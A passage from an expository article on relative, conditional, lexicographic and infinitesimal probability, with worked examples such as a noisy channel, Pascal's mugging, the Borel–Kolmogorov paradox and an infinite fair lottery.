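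The result of an update is always another relative probability function, because multiplying two such functions entry by entry preserves all three axioms (Sklar's Theorem 8.1). The agent can therefore apply the rule again when more evidence comes in, and the order in which she multiplies makes no difference. Sklar also points out that many algorithms for searching large sets of hypotheses only compare one hypothesis with its neighbours. These algorithms already work without the sum, and he suggests formalizing this practice.

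### A noisy channel

In Sklar's worked example, someone sends one of K possible messages several times over an unreliable line. Each time, the message gets through with probability p. Otherwise the line delivers one of the K messages at random, possibly the right one.

Let the messages be the ten digits and let p be 0.5. The right digit then arrives with probability 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, and each wrong digit arrives with probability 0.5/10 = 0.05. Receiving a 4 is 0.55/0.05 = 11 times as likely if the sender sent 4 as if she sent 7, so it multiplies the ratio of those two hypotheses by 11. Receiving a 7 divides the ratio by 11. Receiving a 2 leaves it alone, because a 2 is equally likely on both. If all the digits were equally likely to begin with, the result is

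P(h1, h2 | receptions) = (1 + pK/(1 − p))^(c1 − c2),

where c1 and c2 count how often each of the two digits arrived. With K = 10 and p = 0.5, the number in the outer brackets is 11.

Suppose 4 arrives five times, 7 arrives twice and nothing else arrives. The difference between the counts is three, so 4 is 11³ = 1,331 times as likely as 7 to have been sent. Counts of 53 and 50 would give the same ratio, since only the difference matters. If we knew that the sender chose 7 a hundred times as often as 4, we would multiply by 1/100 and get about 13.

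The relative rule requires a sum only when we want the probability of 4 itself, rather than its ratio to 7. Relative to a digit that never arrived, 4 has the value 11⁵ = 161,051, 7 has the value 121, and the other eight digits have the value 1 each. These values add up to 161,180, so the probability of 4 is 161,051/161,180, or about 0.9992.

### What evidence can do to each value

Enough evidence can raise any positive ratio past 1, however small it starts. Bostrom's Pascal begins with a ratio of about 1 to 10 quadrillion between the probability that the mugger will keep his promise and the probability that he will break it. Each piece of evidence that is twice as likely if he will keep it than if he will break it doubles the ratio. Since 2^53 is about 9 × 10^15, 53 doublings bring the ratio to about 0.9, and one more takes it past 1. Similarly, a two-headed coin always lands heads and a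 fair coin does so half the time, so each head doubles the probability of "two-headed" relative to "fair". Someone who began at 1 to 10 quadrillion would be close to even after 53 heads in a row.

Yudkowsky, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, measures such changes in decibels of log odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the decibel value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Pascal's probability of 10^−16 is about −160 decibels. Doubling the odds adds about 3 decibels, and multiplying them by 100 adds 20. The distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes about 10 decibels, while going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02. A probability of 0 is at minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

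The same thing happens to a relative probability of 0. The table gives the posterior ratio for every combination of values, where r and L are positive finite numbers.

| Prior ratio | Likelihood ratio L | Likelihood ratio 0 | Likelihood ratio ∞ | Likelihood ratio * |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | r · L | 0 | ∞ | * |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | * | * |
| ∞ | ∞ | * | ∞ | * |
| * | * | * | * | * |

The row for 0 is Sklar's Theorem 8.2. If h1 is infinitely less likely than h2 before the evidence, afterwards it is either still infinitely less likely or incomparable with h2. The bottom row is Theorem 8.3, by which incomparable hypotheses stay incomparable. Evidence can move a ratio from the positive numbers to 0 or ∞, and from there to *, but never back. So if one piece of evidence makes h1 infinitely less likely than h2 and another does the reverse, nothing the agent learns later will make them comparable again.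 Sklar compares this to a statistical model that fills up with NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for 0/0.

Sklar does not apply these theorems to Pascal's mugging, but doing so is simple. Suppose Pascal decides that the mugger is infinitely less likely to keep his promise than to break it, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0. The mugger then fills the alley with gold, which we can assume is a trillion times as likely if he is going to keep his promise. The new ratio is 10^12 × 0 = 0. The ratio stays at 0, as a credence of 0 would have, because a trick or a hallucination could also explain the gold with some positive probability. If the ratio had started at 10^−16, the gold would have raised it to 10^−4.

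Relative probability improves on a credence of 0 in one respect. If two muggers make promises that are infinitely unlikely but in the same possibility class, evidence can still make one promise ten times as likely as the other.

### Cromwell's rule and whether 0 and 1 are probabilities

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to reserve a prior probability of 0 for logical falsehoods and 1 for logical truths. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley would assign a probability of perhaps one in a million to the moon being made of green cheese. Someone who assigns that hypothesis 0 will not change her mind even if astronauts bring back samples of the cheese.

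For relative probability, Sklar interprets the rule as a preference for priors with a single possibility class. This is awkward for his theory, because real-valued credences can express everything that such priors can. Zeros and infinities can then enter only through the evidence.

Yudkowsky goes further and proposes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. He argues that odds represent uncertainty just as legitimately as probabilities do, and that a probability of 1 converts to infinite odds. In log odds, 0 and 1 become minus and plus infinity. Infinity is not an integer, and treating it as one requires special rules to avoid contradictions. He would exclude 0 and 1 from the probabilities for a similar reason. He admits this would mean rederiving theorems that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, but he doubts that anyone can list all the possibilities, since even a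 die might land on its edge.

Mathematicians reply that the theory needs both 0 and 1. The whole outcome space has probability 1 because some outcome must occur, and one coin toss landing both heads and tails has probability 0 because it cannot happen. The infinitely fine dart adds events that have probability 0 but aren't contradictory. The conversion to odds doesn't count against 1 either, because it works in a number system that includes infinity.

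The reply succeeds mathematically, but it doesn't refute Lindley's practical advice. Sklar takes the mathematicians' side with a system that admits 0, ∞ and *, although Yudkowsky wanted a theory without "magic symbols with special behaviors".

### When the evidence rules out the favourite

Sklar's rule can also fail to give an answer when the answer is obvious. Suppose a magician hands an agent a coin that she considers infinitely more likely to have two heads (h1) than to be fair (h2). She tosses it and it lands tails. A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so she should conclude that the coin is fair. But the prior ratio of h1 to h2 is ∞ and the likelihood ratio is 0/(1/2) = 0, so the rule gives a posterior ratio of ∞ · 0 = *.

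A conditional probability system, which takes conditional probabilities as basic, correctly gives probability 1 to the coin being fair, given that it landed tails. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2018) describes an agent who reasons this way. She has an ordered list of hypotheses about how the world works and judges everything by the first one. If she observes something that has probability 0 under that hypothesis, she discards that hypothesis and judges by the next.

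Sklar's own account of events agrees with this if we apply it to combinations of hypothesis and evidence instead of multiplying. "Two-headed and tails" is the empty event and "fair and tails" is not, so the posterior ratio of h1 to h2 is 0, and the agent's belief moves entirely to h2.

The multiplication goes wrong because a likelihood of 0 can mean either that the evidence is impossible on a hypothesis or that it is only infinitely unlikely. Suppose the agent hears the result of the toss from a friend, who is infinitely unlikely to misreport it. The friend says "tails". Either the coin is fair or the friend has made a mistake, and both were infinitely unlikely. The agent's prior and likelihoods do not determine which is the better explanation. To see this, let the coin be fair with a small probability ε, and let the friend report "tails" for a two-headed coin with probability δ. As both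 shrink to 0, the posterior ratio of h1 to h2 approaches the limit of δ/(ε/2).

- If δ = ε, the ratio approaches 2.
- If δ = ε², it approaches 0, so the coin is fair.
- If δ = √ε, it approaches ∞, so the friend is wrong.

In this case * is the correct answer, and the agent needs a further judgement to replace it. Sklar's rule also gives * for the observed toss, because it multiplies the same two values, ∞ and 0, in both cases. An agent can avoid the unnecessary * by deleting impossible hypotheses from her outcome space before she multiplies. This preserves the ratios among the remaining hypotheses, however unlikely they were to begin with.

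In the noisy channel example, the result can depend on when one takes the limit. Sklar does not work out this case, but it follows from his formula. Suppose the line delivers one 4 and one 7. For any p below 1, the two digits are equally likely to be the message because each was received once, so the limit of their ratio as p approaches 1 is also 1. If we take the limit of each likelihood ratio first, the 4 contributes ∞, the 7 contributes 0, and the product is *. If we set p to exactly 1, the line never makes a mistake, so receiving both a 4 and a 7 rules out all ten digits, and every comparison between different digits becomes *. Multiplying before taking the limit is therefore safer.

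### Exact measurements

Likelihood ratios of 0 and ∞ also arise in ordinary statistics, when a program treats a measurement as exact. Wu, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming*, give the example of a student who is equally likely to be American or Indian. American grades go up to 4 and Indian grades up to 10. In each country 1% of students have the top grade, and the rest are spread evenly over the range. The student's grade is exactly 4.

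An American has that grade with probability 0.01. An Indian has it with probability 0, because it is a single point on a continuous range, so the student must be American. But a standard algorithm treats the density at that point, 0.99/10 = 0.099, as a probability. Comparing this with 0.01 makes it seem very probable that the student is Indian. Wu and colleagues correct this by giving each simulated student a weight and a count of the densities used to compute that weight. Their algorithm keeps only the students with the lowest count, treating the others as infinitely less likely.

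The infinite likelihood ratio depends on grades being exact. If universities round them to two decimal places, an Indian student has a grade of 4.00 with probability about 0.001 and an American student with probability about 0.011. The ratio is then about 11, which a strong enough prior could outweigh.

Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, uses a finer system to solve a related problem. A program estimated a person's height and, on half of its runs, took into account a measurement of exactly 2 metres. Its average was about 1.81 metres, but this changed to about 170 centimetres when Jacobs converted all the lengths to centimetres. The program was adding probabilities to densities, which depend on the unit of length. The right answer is 1.7 metres, because runs that require an exact measurement are infinitely less likely than runs that do not.

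Jacobs writes each weight as r · ε^n, where r is a real number, n is a whole number and ε is infinitely small. To multiply two weights, we multiply the values of r and add the values of n. This notation is much like Streufert's coefficients and powers, and it handles both versions of the magician's coin. Let "two-headed" start with weight 1 and "fair" with weight ε. After the agent sees tails, the weights are exactly 0 and ε/2, so the coin is fair. If she only hears "tails" from a friend who mistakes heads for tails with probability ε, the weights are ε and ε/2, so "two-headed" is twice as likely as "fair".

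Measurements provide a natural way to choose the powers of ε, because each exact reading stands for a narrow interval whose width is proportional to ε and so contributes one power. There is no similar basis for deciding whether to assign ε or ε² to the possibility that a magician's coin is fair.

Saad (2026) argues in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* that, even for measurements, limits of this kind do not provide a proper conditional distribution. Take an event E of probability 0 and a sequence of larger events, each with positive probability, that shrink down to it. Given any of the larger events, the probability of E is 0, so its limit is 0. But a distribution conditional on E should give E probability 1. Saad proves that no countably additive distribution agrees with the limits for every event, and instead conditions on the result of a whole measurement, as Kolmogorov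 did. The objection is serious for infinite spaces. It does not affect Sklar's theory, because in a finite space a shrinking sequence of events must eventually stop changing, so events of positive probability cannot shrink down to an event of probability 0.

### Storing relative probabilities on a computer

Sklar also suggests how to store a relative probability function on a computer. Each outcome has a label for its possibility class and a number, ℓ, which is the logarithm of its value within that class. A separate record, Q, holds the comparisons between classes, which are 0, ∞ or *, or 1 for a class compared with itself. To compare two outcomes, the program calculates

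P(h1, h2) = Q(class of h1, class of h2) · e^(ℓ(h1) − ℓ(h2)).

When evidence makes some members of a class infinitely less likely than others, or incomparable with them, the program has to split the class.

The logarithms prevent underflow, in which a computer rounds a very small positive number to 0. *orderStatMoments* (2026), a paper on software for the statistical language R, explains that the usual number format has about sixteen significant digits and loses precision below about 2.2 × 10^−308. Products of many probabilities soon fall below that limit. Suppose the noisy channel delivers 1,000 digits, of which 550 are 4s and 50 are each of the other digits. That exact sequence has a probability of about 10^−728 if the message was 4 and about 10^−1249 if it was 7. A computer would round both to 0 and return NaN ("not a number") for their ratio, although the true ratio is 11^500. That ratio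 is also too large for the format, but its natural logarithm, about 1,199, is easy to store.

Without logarithms, rounding could turn a positive ratio into 0, ∞ or *, and no later evidence would restore it. Sixteen digits are also too few to distinguish 1 − 10^−17 from 1, so a program that stored only the probability that a mugger will break his promise could round it to 1, leaving no chance that he will keep it.

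Converting back to ordinary probabilities requires adding numbers stored as logarithms. This means exponentiating them first, which can cause underflow or overflow again. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logarithm from all of them before exponentiating. According to *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019), any underflow is then harmless unless the lost terms make up a significant part of the sum.

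Programs that use real-valued credences can also store logarithms, and *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation* (2025) extends the idea to matrix products far beyond the usual limits. Sklar's addition is the class label, but someone still has to decide which outcomes go in which class. The label does not record impossibility, since ℓ must be a finite number, so the program has to delete impossible outcomes separately.

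Logarithms would not change Pascal's decision, because a computer can store 10^−16 without them. An agent whose prior shrinks in proportion to the size of a promise could use logarithms to store the reciprocal of a tower of four threes, which has a logarithm of about −8 trillion. But with a tower of five threes, the logarithm is too large for the format, and the threat from Yudkowsky's mugger involves a number far larger than that tower.

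## Conditional and lexicographic probability

A relative probability function starts from comparisons between outcomes. An older tradition starts from conditional probabilities and treats the ordinary probability of an event as its probability given the whole outcome space. Hájek defends this approach. He argues that the ratio formula, P(A and B)/P(B), is an analysis of conditional probability, not a definition, because people had the concept long before the formula. They use it, for example, when they say that the unions will probably be pleased if unemployment drops. An analysis can be wrong, and Hájek thinks this one is, because it gives no value for some conditional probabilities that have one.

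The random point on the equator raises one such question, because the equator has probability 0. In other cases the condition has no probability, not even 0. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line from 0 to 1. Using the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, mathematicians can divide the line into an infinite list of sets that are shifted copies of one another, where points shifted past 1 re-enter at 0. Shifting a set should not change its probability, so all the copies must have the same probability. If that probability were 0, the total would be 0, and if it were positive, the total would be infinite, but the total has to be 1. The copies therefore have no probability. Even so, given that the dart landed in a particular copy, the probability that it landed there is surely 1, and the probability that an unrelated fair coin landed heads is still one half.

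Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. When P(A and B) and P(B) have exact values and P(B) is positive, the probability of A given B must equal their ratio. The remaining cases require separate axioms for conditional probability.

### Rényi's axioms and Popper functions

Halpern traces the idea of taking conditional probability as basic to John Maynard Keynes in 1921, and credits Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti with the first formal versions in the 1930s. The usual axioms are essentially those that Rényi published in 1955. An agent has a collection of conditioning events, which never includes the empty event. For every conditioning event U and every event V, P(V | U) is a number from 0 to 1, and

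- P(U | U) = 1.
- If V and V′ cannot both happen, then P(V or V′ | U) = P(V | U) + P(V′ | U).
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) · P(X | U).

The last axiom is the chain rule, which is the ratio formula rearranged when U is the whole space and X has positive probability. When X has probability 0, so does V, and the equation becomes 0 = P(V | X) · 0, which holds for any value of P(V | X). The chain rule still links probabilities conditional on different events of probability 0. For example, if three points are equally likely given that the dart hit one of the three, then any two of them must be equally likely given that it hit one of those two.

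A Popper function satisfies these axioms and three conditions on the conditioning events. Each must be an event to which the function assigns probabilities. Any event that contains a conditioning event must be one too. And if V has positive probability given U, the agent must be able to condition on "U and V". It follows that the whole space is a conditioning event, so everything the agent can condition on has an unconditional probability. The agent can therefore condition on the equator, which has probability 0, but not on the shifted copies of a set, which have no probability unless one gives up countable additivity and assigns every copy probability 0.

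The condition on larger events excludes some incoherent beliefs that Rényi's axioms allow. Halpern gives an example with four outcomes in which the agent can condition only on pairs. The agent thinks w1 and w2 are equally likely, w2 is twice as likely as w4, w4 and w3 are equally likely, and w3 is twice as likely as w1. Multiplying these ratios makes w1 four times as likely as itself. The chain rule does not forbid this, because it applies only when one conditioning event lies inside another, and no pair contains a different pair. If the agent must also condition on all four outcomes together, no assignment of probabilities is consistent with these beliefs. Sklar's composition axiom excludes them without that step, because it multiplies the ratios directly.

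### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

The axioms place few limits on probabilities conditional on a line or a point, and the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox shows why choosing these probabilities is hard. A point is chosen at random on the Earth's surface, with equal areas equally likely. The band within 30 degrees of the equator covers half of the surface, so the point lies in it with probability 1/2. If the point lies on the Greenwich meridian, which runs from pole to pole, how likely is it to be in the band?

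Measuring by length gives 1/3, because 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees lie in the band. A strip of even width that shrinks onto the meridian gives the same answer. But learning the longitude to within a degree, then a minute, then a second narrows the possible locations to a wedge that shrinks onto the meridian. The wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Exactly half of its area lies in the band however thin it is, so this approach gives 1/2.

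Kolmogorov's account allows both answers because it conditions on the result of a whole measurement. Measuring longitude gives a probability of 1/2, while a different measurement that picks out the same meridian could give 1/3. A Popper function can give only one answer, because it takes the event as input but not the measurement.

Either choice has a drawback. If the agent uses length, she answers 1/3 for every meridian. Before she learns the longitude, her credence that the point is in the band is 1/2, yet she knows it will drop to 1/3 whatever the longitude is. If she answers 1/2 instead, she thinks a point on a meridian is more likely to be near the equator than near a pole, although a uniform sphere has no special points and she could have drawn the equator anywhere. Taking conditional probability as basic allows a value where the ratio formula gives none, but Rényi's axioms permit both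 answers, so the agent has to find the value herself.

### Lists of distributions

Lexicographic probability is another way to handle the same cases. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) represents an agent's beliefs as an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions. The agent compares two events by their probabilities in the first distribution and moves down the list only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters and then by their second.

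Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die that could land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the last gives each of the eight corners 1/8. Landing on an edge is then infinitely less likely than landing on a face, and infinitely more likely than landing on a corner. If the agent left out the last distribution, corners would have probability 0 in both remaining distributions, and she would treat them as impossible.

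When she learns something, she deletes every distribution that gave it probability 0 and applies the ratio formula to each of the rest. If she learns that the die did not land on a face, she deletes the top distribution, and each edge has probability 1/12 in the new top distribution. If she learns that it landed on face 1 or on one of the edges or corners around it, she keeps all three distributions. Face 1 has probability 1 in the first, its four edges have 1/4 each in the second, and its four corners have 1/4 each in the third.

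The rule from Blume and colleagues also applies to Pascal's mugging, which they do not discuss. Suppose that in Pascal's top distribution the mugger is certain to break his promise, and in the next he is certain to keep it. If the top distribution gives an alley full of gold any positive probability, seeing the gold leaves Pascal as sceptical as he was with a relative probability of 0. If it gives the gold probability 0, he deletes that distribution and becomes certain that the mugger will keep his promise. Either way, his confidence in the mugger cannot grow gradually, as it would if he started with a credence of 10^−16.

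### One example in each form

Kohlberg and Reny's relative probability spaces use comparisons, as Sklar's functions do, but define every comparison. Streufert (2006) notes in *Products of Several Relative Probabilities* that his tables of ratios are equivalent to these spaces and to the conditional probability systems that Roger Myerson introduced into game theory in 1986.

In the limit of Sklar's three-outcome example, a is infinitely more likely than b and c, and b is twice as likely as c. The same beliefs look like this in each system:

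| System | How it represents the example |
|---|---|
| Relative probability | P(a, b) = ∞, P(a, c) = ∞, P(b, c) = 2 |
| Conditional probability | P(a \| U) = 1 for every U that includes a; P(b \| b or c) = 2/3; P(c \| b or c) = 1/3 |
| Lexicographic probability | (1, 0, 0), then (0, 2/3, 1/3) |
| Infinitesimal probability | 1 − ε, 2ε/3 and ε/3, where ε is infinitesimal |

We get a ratio from conditional probabilities by dividing P(x | x or y) by P(y | x or y). For b and c, the ratio is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2.

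Halpern builds the list by finding the smallest event with probability 1, here {a}, and putting the distribution conditional on it first. He then repeats this on the remaining outcomes. Given that a did not happen, the smallest event with probability 1 is {b, c}, so the distribution conditional on {b, c} comes next. Each event found this way is one of Sklar's possibility classes.

Sklar allows the relative probability of two events to be undefined, which neither Kohlberg and Reny's spaces nor a list of distributions allows. Rényi's axioms can allow it too, because the agent chooses which events to condition on. The detective with four suspects could condition on "a member of staff did it" and on "a stranger did it" without conditioning on "one or the other did it". A Popper function would make her compare the two, because it also conditions on that third event.

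### Comparing the parts that do not overlap

The relative probability function in this example ranks "a or b" no higher than a alone, but the conditional probabilities contain enough information to do so. To compare two events A and B, suppose that exactly one of them happens and ask which it is more likely to be. A is more likely than B if

P(A but not B | exactly one of A and B) > P(B but not A | exactly one of A and B).

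If exactly one of "a or b" and "a" happens, then b happens. Given b, the probability that "a or b" happens without a is 1, and the probability that a happens without "a or b" is 0, so "a or b" is more likely. By the same reasoning, any event is more likely than any smaller event it contains, as long as the agent can condition on the difference. Supporters of regularity therefore get much of what they want, since every possible event ranks above the impossible one and the agent needs only real-valued conditional credences.

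The rule is flawed because two events can each tie with a third but not with each other. With the die, given that exactly one of "face 1" and "face 2 or any edge" happens, each has probability 1/2, because the edges contribute nothing, so the two events tie. "Face 1" also ties with "face 2". But "face 2 or any edge" ranks above "face 2". On a finite space, strict rankings are still transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

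A lexicographic agent avoids the problem. Her top distribution gives "face 1" and "face 2 or any edge" the same probability, 1/6. Her next distribution gives them 0 and 1, so she ranks the event with the edges higher. She considers the edges even when the faces in the two events differ, whereas the rule based on conditional probability considers them only when both events contain the same faces.

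### Which systems are equivalent

Halpern proves that on a finite space every Popper function corresponds to exactly one list of distributions in which no outcome has positive probability under more than one distribution. The die's list meets this condition. When the agent can condition on every non-empty event, these lists contain the same information as Kohlberg and Reny's spaces and as those of Sklar's functions that have no undefined comparisons.

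Lists with overlapping distributions can express more than conditional probabilities can. Blume and colleagues describe a coin that can land on heads, tails or its edge, with the top distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0) followed by (1/2, 0, 1/2). Heads and tails tie in the top distribution and the next one favours heads, so heads is more likely than tails, but by less than any positive fraction. Conditional probabilities cannot express this difference, because given heads or tails, each has probability 1/2. Blume and colleagues show that adding a fourth outcome, in which someone rigs the toss to land heads, can remove the overlap. The list becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) followed by (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). But if nobody can tell a rigged head from a fair one, nobody can bet on the difference, and it is unclear what the separate probabilities would mean.

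Infinitesimal probabilities can also express the slight advantage of heads. Halpern calls two systems equivalent if they rank all bets with real-valued payoffs in the same order. By this standard, lexicographic lists and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent on finite spaces. The philosopher Vann McGee concluded that infinitesimals and Popper functions "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees because the two match only if we ignore infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities, and those differences can decide which bet an agent prefers.

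On infinite spaces, the correspondence between Popper functions and lists of distributions depends on countable additivity, Kolmogorov's rule for adding probabilities over infinite sequences of events. Wolfgang Spohn proved that if we require it, each Popper function corresponds to exactly one list in which every distribution gives probability 1 to some event that all the earlier ones gave probability 0. These lists can be infinitely long, but they must have a first member. Without countable additivity, Halpern gives two Popper functions that no list can represent.

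- Someone picks a whole number at random, and all numbers are equally likely. Given any finite set of numbers, each has the same conditional probability. A list would need a distribution that gives every whole number the same positive probability, and enough of those would add up to more than 1.
- Each whole number is infinitely more likely than the one before, so there is no most likely number with which a list could begin.

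An infinitesimal probability function can represent the random number by giving each possible value probability ε. On infinite spaces, infinitesimal probabilities are strictly more general than lexicographic lists of probability measures, even with a suitable version of countable additivity.

A countably additive Popper function, the kind in Spohn's theorem, cannot treat all the points that an infinitely fine dart might hit alike, although that was the original reason for wanting to compare them. Suppose it makes any two points equally likely, given that the dart hit one of them. By the chain rule, the points on any infinite list then all have the same probability, given that the dart hit a point on the list. By countable additivity those probabilities add up to 1, which is impossible for infinitely many equal numbers. Halpern describes a list of distributions for the line that starts with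 the uniform distribution, followed by a separate distribution for each point. It allows an agent to condition on any point, but it also makes the dart infinitely more likely to hit whichever of two points comes earlier in an arbitrary order.

Lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities also lack a kind of continuity. In another of Halpern's examples, an outcome w has probability 1/3 in the top distribution and 0 in the next. An infinite series of other outcomes has probabilities 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on in the top distribution, which add up to 1/3, and positive probabilities in the next. Any finite number of these outcomes combined is less likely than w. All of them combined are more likely than w, because they tie with it in the top distribution and have a higher probability in the next. With real-valued probabilities, if every finite combination is less likely than w, the infinite combination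 can be at most as likely as w.

### Weak and strong independence

Kohlberg and Reny developed their theory to define independence for events of probability zero. For ordinary probabilities, two variables are independent if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities for the other. Kohlberg and Reny distinguish weak and strong independence, which differ when some values are infinitely unlikely.

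Halpern shows the difference with an example that we can restate using two machines. The first can work, jam or overheat, and the second can work or fail. Let ε shrink to 0 in the following probabilities:

| | Second works | Second fails |
|---|---|---|
| First works | 1 − 3ε − 3ε² | ε |
| First jams | ε | ε² |
| First overheats | ε | 2ε² |

In the limit, each machine is certain to be working, whether we learn that the other works or that it fails. The machines are therefore weakly independent. But suppose we know that the first machine has either jammed or overheated. The two faults are equally likely if we know nothing about the second machine, but overheating becomes twice as likely as jamming if we learn that the second has failed. The second machine's state therefore does give us information about the first.

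Strong independence excludes this because it requires the relative probabilities to be the limit of ordinary distributions in which the variables are independent. In any such distribution, the ratio of jamming to overheating is the same whether the second machine works or fails, so the limits of the two ratios must be equal, but here they are 1 and 1/2. Kohlberg and Reny's main theorem characterizes strong independence as weak independence combined with a condition called exchangeability.

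Streufert gives a test that uses only ratios. We multiply relative probabilities and cancel whatever appears on both sides, treating each variable separately. For the machines, consider

P(jams and fails, overheats and fails) · P(overheats and works, jams and works).

"Jams", "overheats", "fails" and "works" each appear once on the left and once on the right of a comma. They all cancel, so the product would have to be 1 if the machines were independent, but it is 1/2 · 1 = 1/2. Streufert's definition of independence requires every such product to equal 1, except that a product containing both 0 and ∞ imposes no constraint.

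### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Most users of these systems are game theorists, who apply them to moves that have probability 0 in an equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Whether a player should avoid such a move often depends on how the others would respond to it, which depends on what they would then believe. Blume and colleagues add that a player may be unwilling to rule out any of an opponent's actions completely, and that the unlikely actions differ from one equilibrium to another. Economists have also used Rényi's axioms outside the theory of equilibrium, as when Yang and Brandenburger (2026) prove a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem from them. Aumann originally proved that people who start with the same probabilities must have the same posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge among them.

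In *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) ask how much a theory should say about beliefs after a surprise. In their example, firms A, B and C decide whether to invest. Each firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns 0. A and B choose at the same time, and C sees only B's choice before choosing. In equilibrium all three invest and earn 3/2 each. The question is what C should do if it sees B stay out.

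If A has invested, C earns 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 by investing too. If A has stayed out, C loses 1/2 by investing. So C should invest only if it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to A having invested. In sequential equilibrium, a standard theory that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, players attribute surprises to independent mistakes. Two mistakes are infinitely less likely than one, however rare a single mistake is, so C remains certain that A invested, and invests too.

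Merotto and Wolitzky require only that the players' beliefs fit a single conditional probability system. C may then suspect that a shock has hit both A and B, and stay out. In fact, C may assign any probability to A having invested, because the axioms do not restrict its belief after this surprise. They still require players to use Bayes' rule wherever it applies, including after a surprise, and their theory rules out some equilibria that rest on irrational threats.

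They also prove that players can replace the conditional probability system with a much simpler ranking. Each point in the game gets a whole-number rank, which measures how strongly the players disbelieve that they will reach it, and a positive probability relative to other points of the same rank. After a surprise, a player considers only the lowest-ranked points that fit what she has seen. C invests if "B alone stayed out" has rank 1 and "A and B both stayed out" has rank 2, and stays out if the ranks are reversed. A full conditional probability system on the game's eight possible endings has 256 × 255 = 65,280 entries, while the ranking has only two numbers for each of the game's 15 points.

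## Infinitesimal probabilities and infinite payoffs

Unlike relative probability functions, infinitesimal probabilities give every event its own number, and we compare two events by dividing one number by the other. An infinitesimal is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, so these probabilities need a number system larger than the reals. Leibniz used infinitesimals in his calculus, but according to Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, people long believed that the idea was inconsistent. Abraham Robinson gave it a rigorous basis in the 1960s.

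### Number systems that contain infinitesimals

We can build Robinson's numbers, the hyperreals, from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for the ordinary number 5. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … stands for an infinitesimal, ε, because it drops below every positive real number without reaching 0. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number, α. We multiply term by term, so ε × α = 1, and ε² is the sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, which is infinitely smaller than ε.

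Two sequences stand for the same number if they differ only at a negligible set of positions. Every finite set of positions is negligible, but that does not determine whether the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0 or 1. It should equal one of them, because it solves the equation x(1 − x) = 0. A free ultrafilter settles all such cases by making either each set of positions or its complement negligible. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, and also that nobody can give an explicit example of one.

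*Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) uses far fewer numbers and no ultrafilter. Its number system is the smallest field that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal, ε. A field is a set of numbers that we can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) without leaving the set. Hammond's numbers are fractions such as (2 + 3ε)/(1 − ε²).

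Hammond wants a field because the probabilities of independent events should determine their joint probabilities by multiplication. With relative probability functions they don't always do so, as the example of the two machines that almost never jam showed. If the machines jam with probabilities ε and ε², "only the first jams" has probability ε(1 − ε²) and "only the second jams" has probability ε²(1 − ε). The first machine is therefore (1 + ε)/ε times as likely to be the one that jams, an infinite but definite ratio. Sklar's multiplication gives * here. Hammond argues that no smaller set of probabilities is adequate for a decision theory that considers what would follow an event of probability 0.

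In 2013, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers proposed non-Archimedean probability, a theory for infinite outcome spaces. A number system is non-Archimedean if it contains positive infinitesimals. Their axioms assign a probability to every subset of the outcome space, give 1 only to the whole space and 0 only to the empty event, and keep the usual addition rule for two events that cannot both happen. Another axiom replaces countable additivity and determines the probability of an event in an infinite space from its probabilities within all the finite parts of that space.

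### A fair lottery on the whole numbers

The standard test for such a theory is a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each equally likely to win. If probabilities are countably additive, a ticket's chance of winning can't be a real number, because equal positive chances would add up to more than 1 and zeros would add up to 0.

One can keep real-valued probabilities for an infinite lottery by dropping countable additivity and defining an event's probability as the limit of its share of the first n tickets as n grows. The even numbers then get 1/2 and each ticket gets 0. But the set of all square numbers also gets 0, so someone who holds every square-numbered ticket gets the same probability of winning as someone who holds one ticket. Wenmackers adds that every ticket can get 0 even when the lottery is unfair. For example, if the even tickets together are twice as likely to win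 as the odd ones in every finite lottery, each ticket still gets 0 in the limit.

We get infinitesimal probabilities by keeping the whole sequence of shares instead of its limit.

- Ticket 3 has the shares 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, …, which differ from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … only at the first two positions. Its probability is therefore ε, and the same goes for every other ticket.
- Six tickets have probability 6ε.
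- All the tickets together have the shares 1, 1, 1, …, so their probability is 1.
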